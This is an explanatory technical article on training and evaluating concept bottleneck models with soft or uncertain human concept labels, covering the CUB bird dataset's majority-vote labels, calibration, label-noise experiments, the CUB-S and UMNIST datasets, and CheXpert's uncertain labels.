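# Training and evaluating concept models on soft or uncertain human concept labels

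## Concept bottleneck models and soft concept labels

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts concepts, which are features people can name, such as "black wings" or "cone-shaped beak". It then predicts the class of the input from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying bird species in photographs. Researchers had built similar models for faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks that predict the class directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Researchers returned to the design because they wanted a model whose intermediate steps a person could read and correct.

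Training a CBM requires people to label the concepts in the training images. These annotators are often unsure and often disagree with each other, but most training sets record only a yes or no for each concept.

### One photograph, two stages

A concept bottleneck model classifies a photograph of a Blue Jay in two steps. The concept predictor, $g$, is an image network that turns the pixels $x$ into one number per concept, such as 0.97 for "blue crown", 0.02 for "yellow crown" and 0.60 for "white belly". The label predictor, $f$, receives only these numbers, so the whole model is $y = f(g(x))$. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, $f$ is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the concept values for each species, and the model predicts the species with the highest sum.

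There are three common ways to train the two halves, given images with concept labels $c$ and class labels $y$:

- In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict $c$ from $x$, and $f$ learns to predict $y$ from the human labels $c$. The two halves meet only at test time.
- In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the outputs of $g$ instead of the human labels.
- In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. When $\lambda$ is small, $g$ can move its concept values away from the labels wherever that helps $f$ get the class right.

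On the bird task, Koh and colleagues measured species errors of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint. An ordinary network trained without concepts had an error of 17.5%. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that joint training gives the best classification and independent training the best concept accuracy. The bird results support the claim about classification but not the one about concept accuracy, because the jointly trained model also had the lowest concept error, 3.1% against 3.4% for the other two. On the X-rays, its concept error was slightly higher than theirs.

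The main practical attraction of a CBM is that a person can intervene by correcting its predicted concepts. A person who can see that the jay's belly is white replaces the 0.60 with a 1, and the model recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predictions with the dataset's concept labels, one group at a time (all the wing colours, for instance) and only for parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, especially for the independently trained model, which gained the most because its label predictor had learned from the same kind of values that the person supplies.

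The label predictor in their sequential and joint bird models took raw concept scores as input. These scores have no fixed scale, so an intervention had to set each one to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training, which leaves no obvious way to enter "70% sure". A joint model that passed on probabilities instead made more species errors (22.4%) but responded better to interventions. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) also use models that pass on probabilities, and they let the person intervening enter a probability.

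Much of the later work uses the concept embedding model (CEM), a variant that Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues designed to carry more information per concept (*Concept Embedding Models*, 2022). The network produces two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a mixture of the two, weighted by the predicted probability. An intervention sets that probability to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives only one of the two vectors for that concept.

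### The bird dataset

Nearly all the experiments on uncertain concept labels use the same photo dataset, usually called CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 images of 200 bird species from Flickr and had crowdworkers describe each one using 312 binary attributes in 28 groups. Most attributes concern the colour, pattern or shape of a body part; belly colour, for example, has 15 options. The workers also rated their certainty in each answer as a guess, probable or definite.

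Koh and colleagues note that each of these annotations came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. These image-level labels can differ between two photographs of the same species. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to turn them into class-level labels, one set shared by the whole species. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species, and most later papers use the same 112. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large image collection on which researchers usually pretrain their networks, so a test image may not be entirely new to the model.

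### Hard labels, soft labels and what training aims at

A hard concept label is either 0 or 1. A soft label can be any value between 0 and 1, which we interpret as the probability that the concept is present.

Suppose annotators give an image $x$ the label $c$ for some concept, and the model predicts $p$. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\ell(c,p) = -c\log p-(1-c)\log(1-p).$$

Labels for the same input can vary. Call their average $\eta$. The label $c$ enters the loss only as a multiplier, so averaging the loss over all the labels simply puts $\eta$ in its place:

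$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] = -\eta\log p-(1-\eta)\log(1-p).$$

The slope of this expression in $p$ is $(p-\eta)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative when $p$ is below $\eta$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss has a single minimum, at $p=\eta$. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) reaches the same result by splitting the loss into a term that depends only on the labels and a second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between labels and prediction, which is zero only when the two match.

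So the best possible prediction is the average label given the input, whether the labels are soft or hard. One soft label of 0.7 sets the same target as ten hard labels, seven of them 1 and three of them 0. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs and a distribution of human votes for each. They trained one network on the vote shares and another on a single hard label per image, redrawn from the votes before every pass through the data. The two networks had similar log loss against the annotators' votes (0.510 and 0.505, where lower is better), while a network trained on the majority vote scored 0.728. When they kept only five votes per image, the redrawn hard labels did somewhat better than the soft ones. The gain over majority voting seems to come from keeping the disagreement in the data, in either format.

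This result assumes an unweighted loss, but Koh and colleagues gave positive labels more weight because an average CUB concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present. If positives count $w$ times as much as negatives, the best prediction becomes $w\eta/(w\eta+1-\eta)$. With $w=9$, a concept that is present with probability 0.1 gets a prediction of 0.5. Reading such a model's outputs as probabilities is therefore badly misleading, however good the labels are.

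The more basic limit is that the derivation takes the labels as given. Suppose a leaf covers the bird's crown, but the annotators still answer "blue" because they recognise a Blue Jay. The average label for "blue crown" is then close to 1, and a perfectly trained model will also predict a value close to 1, even though the crown is hidden.

### Confidence is not disagreement

Soft labels come from at least two sources. One is stated confidence, as when a single annotator reports being 60% sure that a bird's belly is red. Another is disagreement between annotators, as when three out of five say the belly is red and two say it is not. Both produce a label of 0.6, but in the first case the bird may be standing in shade, while in the second all five annotators may see the belly clearly and disagree about whether reddish-brown counts as red. Koh and colleagues report this disagreement among CUB's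 crowdworkers, some of whom called a belly red where others called it rufous.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked five annotators whether a sentence follows from an image, contradicts it or does neither, and had each annotator rate their own confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.4 on images where all five agreed and about 4.8 on images where they split three to two. Confidence therefore drops when people disagree, but most people on both sides of a split are still fairly sure. The size of the drop may well be different for labels of birds' body parts, since these annotators were judging sentences.

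Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, argue for keeping annotators' confidence, disagreement and reliability separate. They treat low confidence as a sign of noise in the labelling, disagreement among confident and reliable annotators as a sign of real ambiguity in the input, and reliability as a third quantity, since people can be confidently wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, instead combined confidence, second-choice answers and disagreement into soft labels, and found that classifiers trained on them improved in both performance and calibration.

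*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) compares probabilities elicited from a few people with CIFAR-10H's hard votes from about 51 people per image. When few annotators were available, the elicited probabilities were better training labels than the hard votes, but this advantage is no longer clear after accounting for the time annotators spend providing them.

### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

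A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the concepts to which it gives 70%, about 70% should be present according to the reference labels. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formula. One sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

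$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed}(B_m)-\text{predicted}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model predicts the probability of "black wings" for ten photographs. It gives 0.9 to four of them, and three of those four birds have black wings, so the gap is 0.15. It gives 0.2 to the other six, and three of those have black wings, so the gap is 0.30. The ECE is $0.4\times0.15+0.6\times0.30=0.24$, which is poor. Large networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

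A classifier can have a low ECE without using the image. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a classifier that answers "cat" with 70% confidence for every picture in a collection where 70% of the pictures show cats. Its ECE is zero. Similarly, a concept predictor that outputs 0.1 for "yellow crown" on every photograph is perfectly calibrated if a tenth of the birds have yellow crowns. Pavlovic also describes a stricter standard, which compares the prediction for each image with the distribution of human answers for that image. This standard rules out the constant answer, but it requires many annotators per image and defines success as agreement with them.

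Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. For example, a network trained on only three photographs of a rare species may be uncertain about a fourth. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, as when a branch hides the animal's tail, and more training photographs would not reduce it. A single prediction of 0.5 could express either kind. Human labels make the distinction less clear. If a crowdworker has never learned what "rufous" means, the worker's uncertainty is epistemic. But for a model trained on that worker's labels, the uncertainty is part of the target, and collecting more labels from similar workers will not remove it.

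### Three things a concept model can be good at

Concept accuracy measures how often the predicted concepts match the concept labels, and calibration measures how well the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Neither guarantees faithful concept use, which is what people usually want from a CBM. For concept use to be faithful, each concept prediction must be grounded, meaning that it depends on the visible feature it names and changes when that feature changes. The label predictor must also use each concept value as information about that concept, and not for class information hidden in it (called leakage).

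A model could have the first two qualities without the third. Suppose a network recognises the species and then outputs the concept list for that species. On CUB with class-level labels, its concept accuracy could be close to perfect and its probabilities could be well calibrated. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) shows a CBM that behaves much like this. Given a synthetic image of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it still predicted a blue crown, along with every other concept on the Blue Jay list. Koh and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that a model relying on spurious correlations can score high concept accuracy if the test images share those correlations.

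The label predictor can fail separately. In one X-ray experiment, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with very little weight on the concept loss. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, the model's error rose slightly. The label predictor evidently relied on something in the predicted values other than the concepts they stood for.

Modelling annotators' uncertainty may make a model use concepts more faithfully, or only bring its probabilities closer to those of annotators whose labels could themselves reflect knowledge of the class. Researchers have taken four broad positions. Koh and colleagues treat most disagreement between annotators as noise and remove it by a vote within each species. Collins and colleagues think the uncertainty is worth recording, and built CUB-S, a relabelling of CUB with soft labels, so that models can train on it. A third group favours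 predicting a distribution for each concept, because a single probability can hide the model's own uncertainty. Sceptics reply that soft labels may improve only calibration, since a model can closely match its annotators' uncertainty while still inferring the concepts from the class.

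## The case for averaging disagreement away

Treating disagreement as noise makes most sense given how the CUB labels were collected. Wah and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph, a single worker answered one question per group of attributes and marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", or marked the part as not visible. The dataset stores these marks as a score from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely).

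Wah and colleagues themselves warned that the attribute labels contain more error and subjectivity than the species labels. Five workers clicked on each body part in each photograph, and the median click became the label for its position. But only one worker labelled each attribute in each photograph, so if two workers disagree about what "rufous" means, this shows up only as different labels on different photographs of the same species.

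Reducing the error therefore requires pooling labels across photographs, which can reduce it a great deal. Suppose all birds of a species have black wings, and each worker labels them correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Most species have about 60 photographs, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that at least half of 60 such workers are wrong is at most $e^{-2\cdot 60\cdot 0.3^2}=e^{-10.8}$, or less than 1 in 40,000. This bound depends on the birds being alike and on workers not sharing the same mistake. Koh and colleagues think the first assumption mostly holds, with exceptions for hidden parts and for species whose appearance varies with sex or age.

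For the X-ray dataset in the same paper, two radiologists graded each knee, and a third reader stepped in when they differed in certain important ways. If the third agreed with neither, all three met to reach a consensus. These experts were resolving a disagreement about one image, whereas a vote within a species combines opinions about many images, with one opinion per image.

### From 312 attributes to 112

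Koh and colleagues use crows to explain their procedure. Suppose there are 60 photographs of one crow species. In 48 of them the worker marked the wings as black. In five the worker chose another colour, perhaps because glare made the wings look grey, and in seven the wings are hidden.

1. *Vote within the species.* "Black wings" has 48 votes out of 60, or 80%, which is more than half.
2. *Overwrite the image-level labels.* All 60 photographs now get a 1 for "black wings", including the five with another colour and the seven with hidden wings. If only 20 workers had marked black wings, all 60 photographs would get a 0, including those 20.
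3. *Drop rare attributes.* After repeating this for every species and attribute, they keep only the attributes that have a 1 in at least ten species. This leaves 112 of the 312.

"Black wings" passes the last step easily, but many attributes do not. The list of retained attributes in the PyTorch Concepts library's loader for the dataset, *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, contains no red or rufous attribute for any body part. A model trained on the usual 112 concepts therefore has no concept for a Cardinal's most obvious feature, its red plumage. It is also never trained on the crowdworkers' disagreement over red and rufous bellies.

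Koh and colleagues treat the seven crows with hidden wings inconsistently. In training they ignore the visibility marks, so these crows are labelled 1 for "black wings". When they simulate interventions on test images, they use the marks and set every hidden concept to 0. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the effect of this on CUB images for which a model had predicted every concept correctly, so intervening should have changed nothing. Setting the hidden concepts to 0 raised the species error to more than seven times its original level. This increase is to be expected, because every crow in the label predictor's training data had a 1 for "black wings". A 0 therefore counts as evidence for a bird whose wings are some other colour, and no value means "hidden".

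### How much the vote overrides

Bader and colleagues report that only 57.5% of CUB's image-level labels agree with the class-level labels, but this figure covers a narrow subset of labels and doesn't show that the vote changes nearly half the dataset. It includes only the 17 attributes that appear both in their SUB benchmark and among the usual 112. Their description of the method indicates that, for each attribute, they took the images whose species list marks it as present and counted how often the worker had also marked it as present in that image. The calculation excludes labels where the species list marks the attribute as absent.

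Another result in the paper fits this reading. Counting present and absent labels together, agreement is 79.4% for SUB's attributes and 82.5% for all 112 concepts, so the vote changes roughly a fifth of the labels, but unevenly. When the training data label a bird as having one of the 17 attributes, there is a 42.5% chance that the person who looked at the photograph did not mark it. That is close to the worst possible result. If every image has a vote, the chance must be below 50%, because a species gets a 1 only when more than half of its images have a 1.

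Guesses do not seem to account for most of the labels that the vote overrides. When Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, kept only the labels marked "definitely", agreement rose only from about 82% to 84%.

These percentages combine cases that call for different treatment, and agreement rates cannot separate them. If the worker misread a clearly black wing, the vote corrects the label. If the bird really does differ from most of its species, the vote replaces a correct label with a wrong one. If the wing is hidden, the right label depends on whether "black wings" is supposed to describe the bird or the photograph. Bader and colleagues offer some evidence that the attributes themselves are not too vague to recognize, since volunteers picked the intended attribute 94.0% of the time in SUB's synthetic images. But those images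 had been filtered for clarity several times, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary photographs.

### What wrong labels do to a model

The case for voting also depends on how much harm wrong labels do. To measure this, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the same kind of model as Koh and colleagues and flipped each concept label in the training data independently with a fixed probability. They tested this on CUB and on AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes.

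| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy (CUB) | Species accuracy (CUB) | Species accuracy after correcting every concept (CUB) | Class accuracy (AwA2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Flipping even 10% of the concept labels lowered species accuracy on CUB by 16.6 points. Adding errors to the species labels as well made little further difference, so the concept label errors caused nearly all of the drop. Interventions did not fully reverse it. At 40% noise, a model with every concept corrected still did worse than a model trained on clean labels with no corrections.

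The smaller average fall in concept accuracy is misleading because the losses were concentrated in a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. At 40% noise, the model was right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. The label predictor also relied on these vulnerable concepts. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in this group.

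Random flips are probably harsher than the mistakes people make. Only about 10 of every 100 CUB concept labels are "present". Flipping 10% of all the labels turns one of those 10 into "absent" and nine of the other 90 into "present", so half of the 18 labels now marked "present" are false. A real worker might confuse red with rufous or grey with black, but would rarely report pink wings on a crow. The experiment shows that CBMs are fragile when concept labels are wrong, but it is a poor guide to how much damage mistakes by CUB's own workers would do.

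Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, also flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, on CUB, AwA2 and a dataset of celebrity faces. They report that mislabelled concepts reduce performance by 25% in some cases. Their remedy is a different loss, concept preference optimisation (CPO), which they adapted from a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. At each step, the model draws a set of concept values $c'$ from its own predicted probabilities $\pi$. The loss then favours the dataset's labels $c$ over the model's draw:

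$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(c\mid x)-\log\pi(c'\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The labels only have to be better than the model's own guess, which is a weaker assumption than that they are correct. For a single concept, nothing happens when the draw matches the label, and when they differ the update is the same as for cross-entropy. On average, the update is therefore the cross-entropy update multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the label.

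Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels shift the gradient of the CPO loss less than they shift the gradient of cross-entropy. However, CPO makes smaller updates in general, and halving the cross-entropy loss would also satisfy the theorem, so their experiments are better evidence. With no added noise, CPO raised the species accuracy of a jointly trained CBM on CUB from 75.3% to 80.0%.

They also tried a more realistic kind of noise, based on CUB's certainty marks. They flipped each label with probability 0.1 if it was marked "definitely", 0.2 if "probably", 0.3 if "guessing" and 0.4 if the part was not visible. The CBM trained with cross-entropy reached 73.3% and the one trained with CPO reached 79.3%. Concept AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. It fell from 0.937 to 0.876 with cross-entropy and from 0.952 to 0.913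 with CPO.

The ordinary CBM lost only two points of species accuracy here, although at least a tenth of its concept labels were wrong, whereas Park and colleagues' model lost more than 16 points at a 10% flip rate. Joint training may explain part of the difference. Penaloza and colleagues left the species labels intact, and in a joint model those labels also shape the concept predictor. The model can then keep recognising species while its concept values get worse, so stable species accuracy is not good evidence that the concept values are still accurate.

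CPO has a side effect that matters for soft labels. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels for some input say "present", and the model predicts $p$. Cross-entropy is lowest at $p=\eta$. Under CPO, the upward and downward updates cancel when $\eta(1-p)^2=(1-\eta)p^2$, which gives

$$p=\frac{\sqrt{\eta}}{\sqrt{\eta}+\sqrt{1-\eta}}.$$

If 90% of the labels are "present", this is 0.75. Apart from any effect of the classification loss, the model's output therefore ends up closer to 0.5 than the share of "present" labels is. This may well help against random errors, but it means the output cannot be read as the share of people who would say the concept is present.

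Both teams treated the voted labels as the clean baseline and then added errors to them. Their results support the claim that errors harm a model's performance, but not that the workers' original disagreements were errors. Shin and colleagues come closer to testing this. They trained CUB models with and without majority voting, and voting greatly reduced the species error during interventions. In synthetic data, models made more mistakes when concept values varied more within a class, both before and after interventions. Some of voting's advantage is built in, however, because it gives every bird of a species the same list of concepts, and no two species share a list. A person who corrects all the concepts has in effect told the model the species. Correcting every concept brought the error to zero on CUB, but left it at around 29% on SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions.

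### The price of identical labels

After the vote, CUB's 11,788 photographs share 200 lists of concept labels, one for each species. If $C$ is the list and $Y$ the species, then $H(C\mid Y)=0$, meaning that the species determines every concept label. A model that only recognises the species can therefore score 100% on concepts. A model that checks the wings, belly and crown separately can at best match it on concept loss and concept accuracy.

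The careful model would usually do worse because it would lose points for every hidden wing and every unusual bird. Answers from workers who looked at the photographs match the class-level labels 82.5% of the time, while predictions from the models of Koh and colleagues match them about 97% of the time. Some of this gap comes from workers' mistakes, which a good model should not copy. But a model can also gain points by predicting what is typical of the species when the photograph shows something else, and the altered birds in SUB suggest that models do this.

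Shin and colleagues trace a fairness problem to the same cause. Most Black Terns in CUB's photographs have black underparts, but a minority have white ones. After the vote, every Black Tern in the training data is labelled as having black underparts. They found that the model tended to predict black underparts for the minority too, and that this error allowed it to name the species correctly. When it correctly predicted white underparts, it could get the species wrong.

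Shin and colleagues illustrate how this could harm people, using a hypothetical model that predicts someone's occupation from a photograph, with race as one of the concepts. If most physicians in the training data are white, the vote labels all physicians as white, and the model may recognise an Asian physician only if it first predicts that the person is white. They admit that the example is somewhat exaggerated, but the same problem could affect any group that is a minority within its class.

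Interventions can make the problem worse. If a person sees a Black Tern with white underparts and corrects "black underparts" to "white underparts", the correction moves the model away from the right species. The standard benchmark does not show this, because Koh and colleagues take their simulated corrections from the species list, which gives "black underparts" even for the white bird.

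## The case for recording annotators' uncertainty

The vote within each species treats a label that differs from the majority as a likely mistake. Collins and colleagues think the person who gave the label may have had good reason to be unsure. Their argument starts with how researchers simulate interventions, usually treating the person as an oracle who is always right and certain and whose answer should always replace the model's. Real people make mistakes and have doubts. A doctor may be unsure whether an X-ray shows a lung lesion, and even an expert may be wrong or unsure about a bird's tail when it is out of view.

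Collins and colleagues want to let people enter a probability. They accept that these probabilities will often be inaccurate, but argue that forcing people to sound certain may be worse. Matthew Barker, a member of the team, said in the University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?*, "Although machines can be trained with complete confidence, humans often can't provide this."

This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but there is a good statistical reason for it. Averaging ten hard labels can give the same training target as one soft label, but only if people's answers vary in proportion to their doubt. Suppose ten workers look at a half-hidden tail, and each is 60% sure that it is forked. If they have to choose, all ten will sensibly answer "forked". The average label is then 1, so a model trained on it learns to predict a forked tail with certainty, although each worker was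 only 60% sure. Asking the workers how sure they are would help with this in a way that collecting more hard labels would not.

However, recording doubt is useful only if people are less sure when they are more likely to be wrong. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the CUB labels marked "definitely", they dropped about 45% of the labels, but agreement with the species lists barely improved. The workers may have been poor judges of their own accuracy. Alternatively, they may have correctly labelled photographs of birds that looked different from what is typical of their species, or the certainty marks may have been too crude to carry much information.

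### What "probably" leaves out

CUB workers gave one certainty mark for each group of attributes, such as beak shape. Researchers must make two guesses to convert each mark into probabilities they can use for training or interventions.

Turning the label "probably" into a number requires guessing how sure the worker was. It could mean 60% or 90%, and different workers may have meant different things. When Collins and colleagues tried several values, the choice sometimes greatly changed the model's accuracy after interventions.

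The other guess is which options the worker doubted. Collins and colleagues call uncertainty *broad* if it covers all the options in a group and *narrow* if it covers only a few. In their example, an annotator is sure that a beak is not rounded but cannot decide between dagger-shaped and pointed. Suppose this annotator marks "dagger" and "probably", and we take "probably" to mean 70%:

| Beak shape | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
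|---|---|---|
| Dagger | 70% | 70% |
| Pointed | 30% | 30% |
| Rounded | 30% | 0% |
| Each other shape | 30% | 0% |

The broad reading takes the annotator to be 70% sure of every answer, including each "no". This gives strange results for groups with many options. Belly colour has 15 options, so a worker who marks "white" and "probably" would give 70% to white and 30% to each of the other 14 colours. The expected number of colours on the belly would be $0.7+14\times0.3=4.9$. Collins and colleagues found that the broad reading could make interventions considerably less useful, probably because it adds doubt that the annotators never had.

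The narrow reading is more believable, but it requires information that CUB does not contain, such as whether the worker who chose "dagger" also considered "pointed".

CUB also includes class-level soft labels. In the dataset's documentation, Wah and colleagues describe a file that lists, for each species and attribute, the percentage of the time that people thought the attribute was present. For the 60 crows in the earlier example, the figure for black wings would be around 80%. This preserves more information than a majority vote, but a crow with clearly visible black wings still gets the same label as a crow whose wings are hidden.

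### UElic and CUB-S

Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic to ask people for these probabilities directly. It shows a photograph, names an attribute group, and lists the options. The participant ticks the options that seem plausible and drags a bar for each to a value between 0 and 100. Unticked options count as 0. The values do not have to add up to 100, since a wing can be both black and white.

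The team used UElic to create CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and each person labelled all 28 attribute groups for two photographs. This produced $89\times2\times28=4{,}984$ soft annotations, each covering every option in a group. Participants earned $9 an hour, plus a bonus that raised their pay to as much as $10. The bonus was meant to encourage careful answers, though everyone received it.

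All the photographs came from CUB's test set. The team chose about half of them because CBMs and CEMs had misclassified them in each of four training runs. CUB-S covers at most 178 photographs, or 1.5% of CUB, and is probably harder than a random sample. Its average uncertainty is therefore a poor estimate of how unsure people would be about CUB as a whole.

CUB-S records which participant gave each answer, so researchers can study how individuals differ. But it has no equivalent of CUB's "not visible" mark. In one of the team's examples, the bird's back is hidden, and participants could express this only by spreading their probabilities over several options. A probability of 50% for "brown back" could mean that the back is hidden, or that it is visible but could be brown or buff. Ideally, a dataset would record both the probability and the reason for the doubt.

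### How people used the bars

Participants chose 0, 50 and 100 far more often than other values. The peak at 50 is suspicious because the bars started there. Some participants may have meant 50%, but others probably ticked an option without moving the bar, and the two cases look the same in the dataset. Collins and colleagues think the peaks at 0 and 100 come from participants rounding to save effort.

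The same habits may explain why participants, on average, underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones. Someone who sees mostly orange plumage may not bother to tick "red" as well, so a real possibility gets a 0. If they are nearly sure of orange, they may drag that bar to 100. Participants also rarely ticked "buff", a less familiar colour word, even for buff birds. Collins and colleagues suggest correcting such predictable errors during training. They measured the errors against labels averaged over each species, which may be wrong for a particular photograph.

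Most participants had a fairly low calibration error, but a few had a very high one. The low scores are less impressive than they look, because participants got credit for many easy zeros, such as 0% for "purple". Suppose a belly is one of 15 colours, and a participant gives 100% to the wrong colour and 0% to all the others. One of the 14 colours at 0% is present, a gap of 1/14, and the colour at 100% is absent, a gap of 1. The ECE is

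$$\frac{14}{15}\times\frac{1}{14}+\frac{1}{15}\times1=\frac{2}{15}\approx0.13.$$

So a person can be completely certain and completely wrong about the belly and still get a respectable score.

The total that participants gave to each group was nearly always close to 100 for eye colour, but it varied much more for the colour of the upperparts, partly because several colours can be correct at once. Some participants regularly gave totals well above 100, which may also reflect overconfidence.

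Participants placed substantial probability on attributes that the usual filter removes. The filter drops red and rufous, so if a participant gives 60% probability to a red belly and 40% to a rufous one, the whole answer is lost. Only zeros for the other belly colours remain, and these look like confident answers. Collins and colleagues published labels for all 312 attributes but used the usual 112 in their own experiments.

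CUB-S relabels only part of CUB's test set, so Collins and colleagues did not train any models on it. They trained on soft labels derived from CUB's original certainty marks, and used CUB-S to simulate people intervening on the finished models. Their results therefore do not show what a model would learn from labels as detailed as those in CUB-S.

The other limit is that most photographs in CUB-S have only one annotator, so the dataset mainly records stated confidence and contains little information about disagreement. Where several people labeled the same photograph, their answers differed considerably, especially for wing shape and wing pattern. If one person gives 90% to "pointed wings" and the next would have given 20%, the 90% reflects that person as much as the photograph. More annotators per image would help, but probabilities are slow to collect. Repeating the exercise also requires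 the interface, whose code Collins and colleagues list as forthcoming on their project page.

### Simulated doubt in UMNIST

Annotators' uncertainty is hard to check, so Collins and colleagues also built UMNIST, a dataset in which they control the uncertainty. Each example contains ten handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The concepts are whether each digit is a one, and the class is the number of ones.

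A setting $\delta$ between 0 and 1 controls the uncertainty. For each digit, the concept label $c_i$ is a random number:

$$c_i\sim\begin{cases}\text{Unif}(0,\delta) & \text{if digit } i \text{ is a zero,}\\ \text{Unif}(1-\delta,1) & \text{if digit } i \text{ is a one.}\end{cases}$$

The new picture mixes the original, $x_i$, with a randomly chosen picture $z$ of the other digit, so that $c_i$ is the share that comes from a one. If the original digit is a one, the new picture is $c_ix_i+(1-c_i)z$. If it is a zero, the new picture is $(1-c_i)x_i+c_iz$.

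If $\delta=0.4$, a digit that is a one gets a label between 0.6 and 1, such as 0.7. The new picture is then 70% the original image of a one and 30% an image of a zero. A pixel with brightness 0.9 in the one and 0.1 in the zero gets $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$, so a faint zero shows through. The digit still counts as a one in the total.

UMNIST's soft labels have the advantage of describing something visible in the picture, but a model would generally be wrong to treat them as the probability that the original digit was a one. With $\delta=0.4$, the labels for ones start at 0.6, so a label of 0.3 can only belong to a zero and the probability of a one is 0%. With $\delta=0.8$, the same label could belong to either digit, and the probability of a one is 50% if zeros and ones are equally common.

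UMNIST also uses the same $\delta$ for every concept, whereas people are very sure about some features and unsure about others. It is a useful test of how models handle blurred inputs and soft labels, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform with human annotators.

### What "uncertain" means in CheXpert

CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays labeled for 14 observations, such as fractures or fluid around the lungs. Concept-model researchers often use "No Finding" as the class and the other 13 observations as concepts. Each observation can be positive, negative, uncertain or blank, so the dataset appears to record experts' doubts about concepts.

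*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., 2019) describes a rule-based program that extracts labels for the training images from radiologists' written reports, so no radiologist chose the label "uncertain". The program assigns it when a report mentions an observation only in uncertain terms, such as "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema". It does the same for "heart size is stable", because the phrase leaves open whether the heart was already enlarged. The radiologist may have had no doubt about the heart, so the label mixes medical uncertainty with vague writing.

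The program also makes mistakes. Irvin and colleagues compared its output with the judgements of two radiologists who read 1,000 reports. They measured how well it detected uncertainty using the F1 score, which combines the share of uncertain mentions it found with the share of its detections that were correct. The score averaged 0.77 out of 1 but was only 0.29 for lung opacity.

Collins and colleagues report that about 5% of labels are uncertain, but the share varies widely by observation. Pneumonia is labeled uncertain in 8.3% of the training studies and positive in only 2.4%, while fractures are labeled uncertain in 0.3% and positive in 3.9%. How uncertain labels are treated therefore matters much more for pneumonia than for fractures.

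Researchers have converted the "uncertain" label to a number in different ways. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) sets it to 0, the same as negative, which discards the uncertainty. Collins and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their simulations. The best value probably depends on the observation. Irvin and colleagues found that treating "uncertain" as positive worked better than treating it as negative for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), while the reverse was true for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). They tested this on only 200 studies, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

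For those 200 studies, three radiologists graded their own certainty from the images as "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". These grades would have made much better soft labels, but Irvin and colleagues reduced each one to yes or no and took a majority vote because they needed a firm standard for testing their models.

### Datasets with several experts per image

Some medical datasets preserve disagreement better than CUB-S. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) argues more generally for publishing every annotator's labels, partly because researchers have improved models by including disagreement in the training loss or by modelling each annotator separately.

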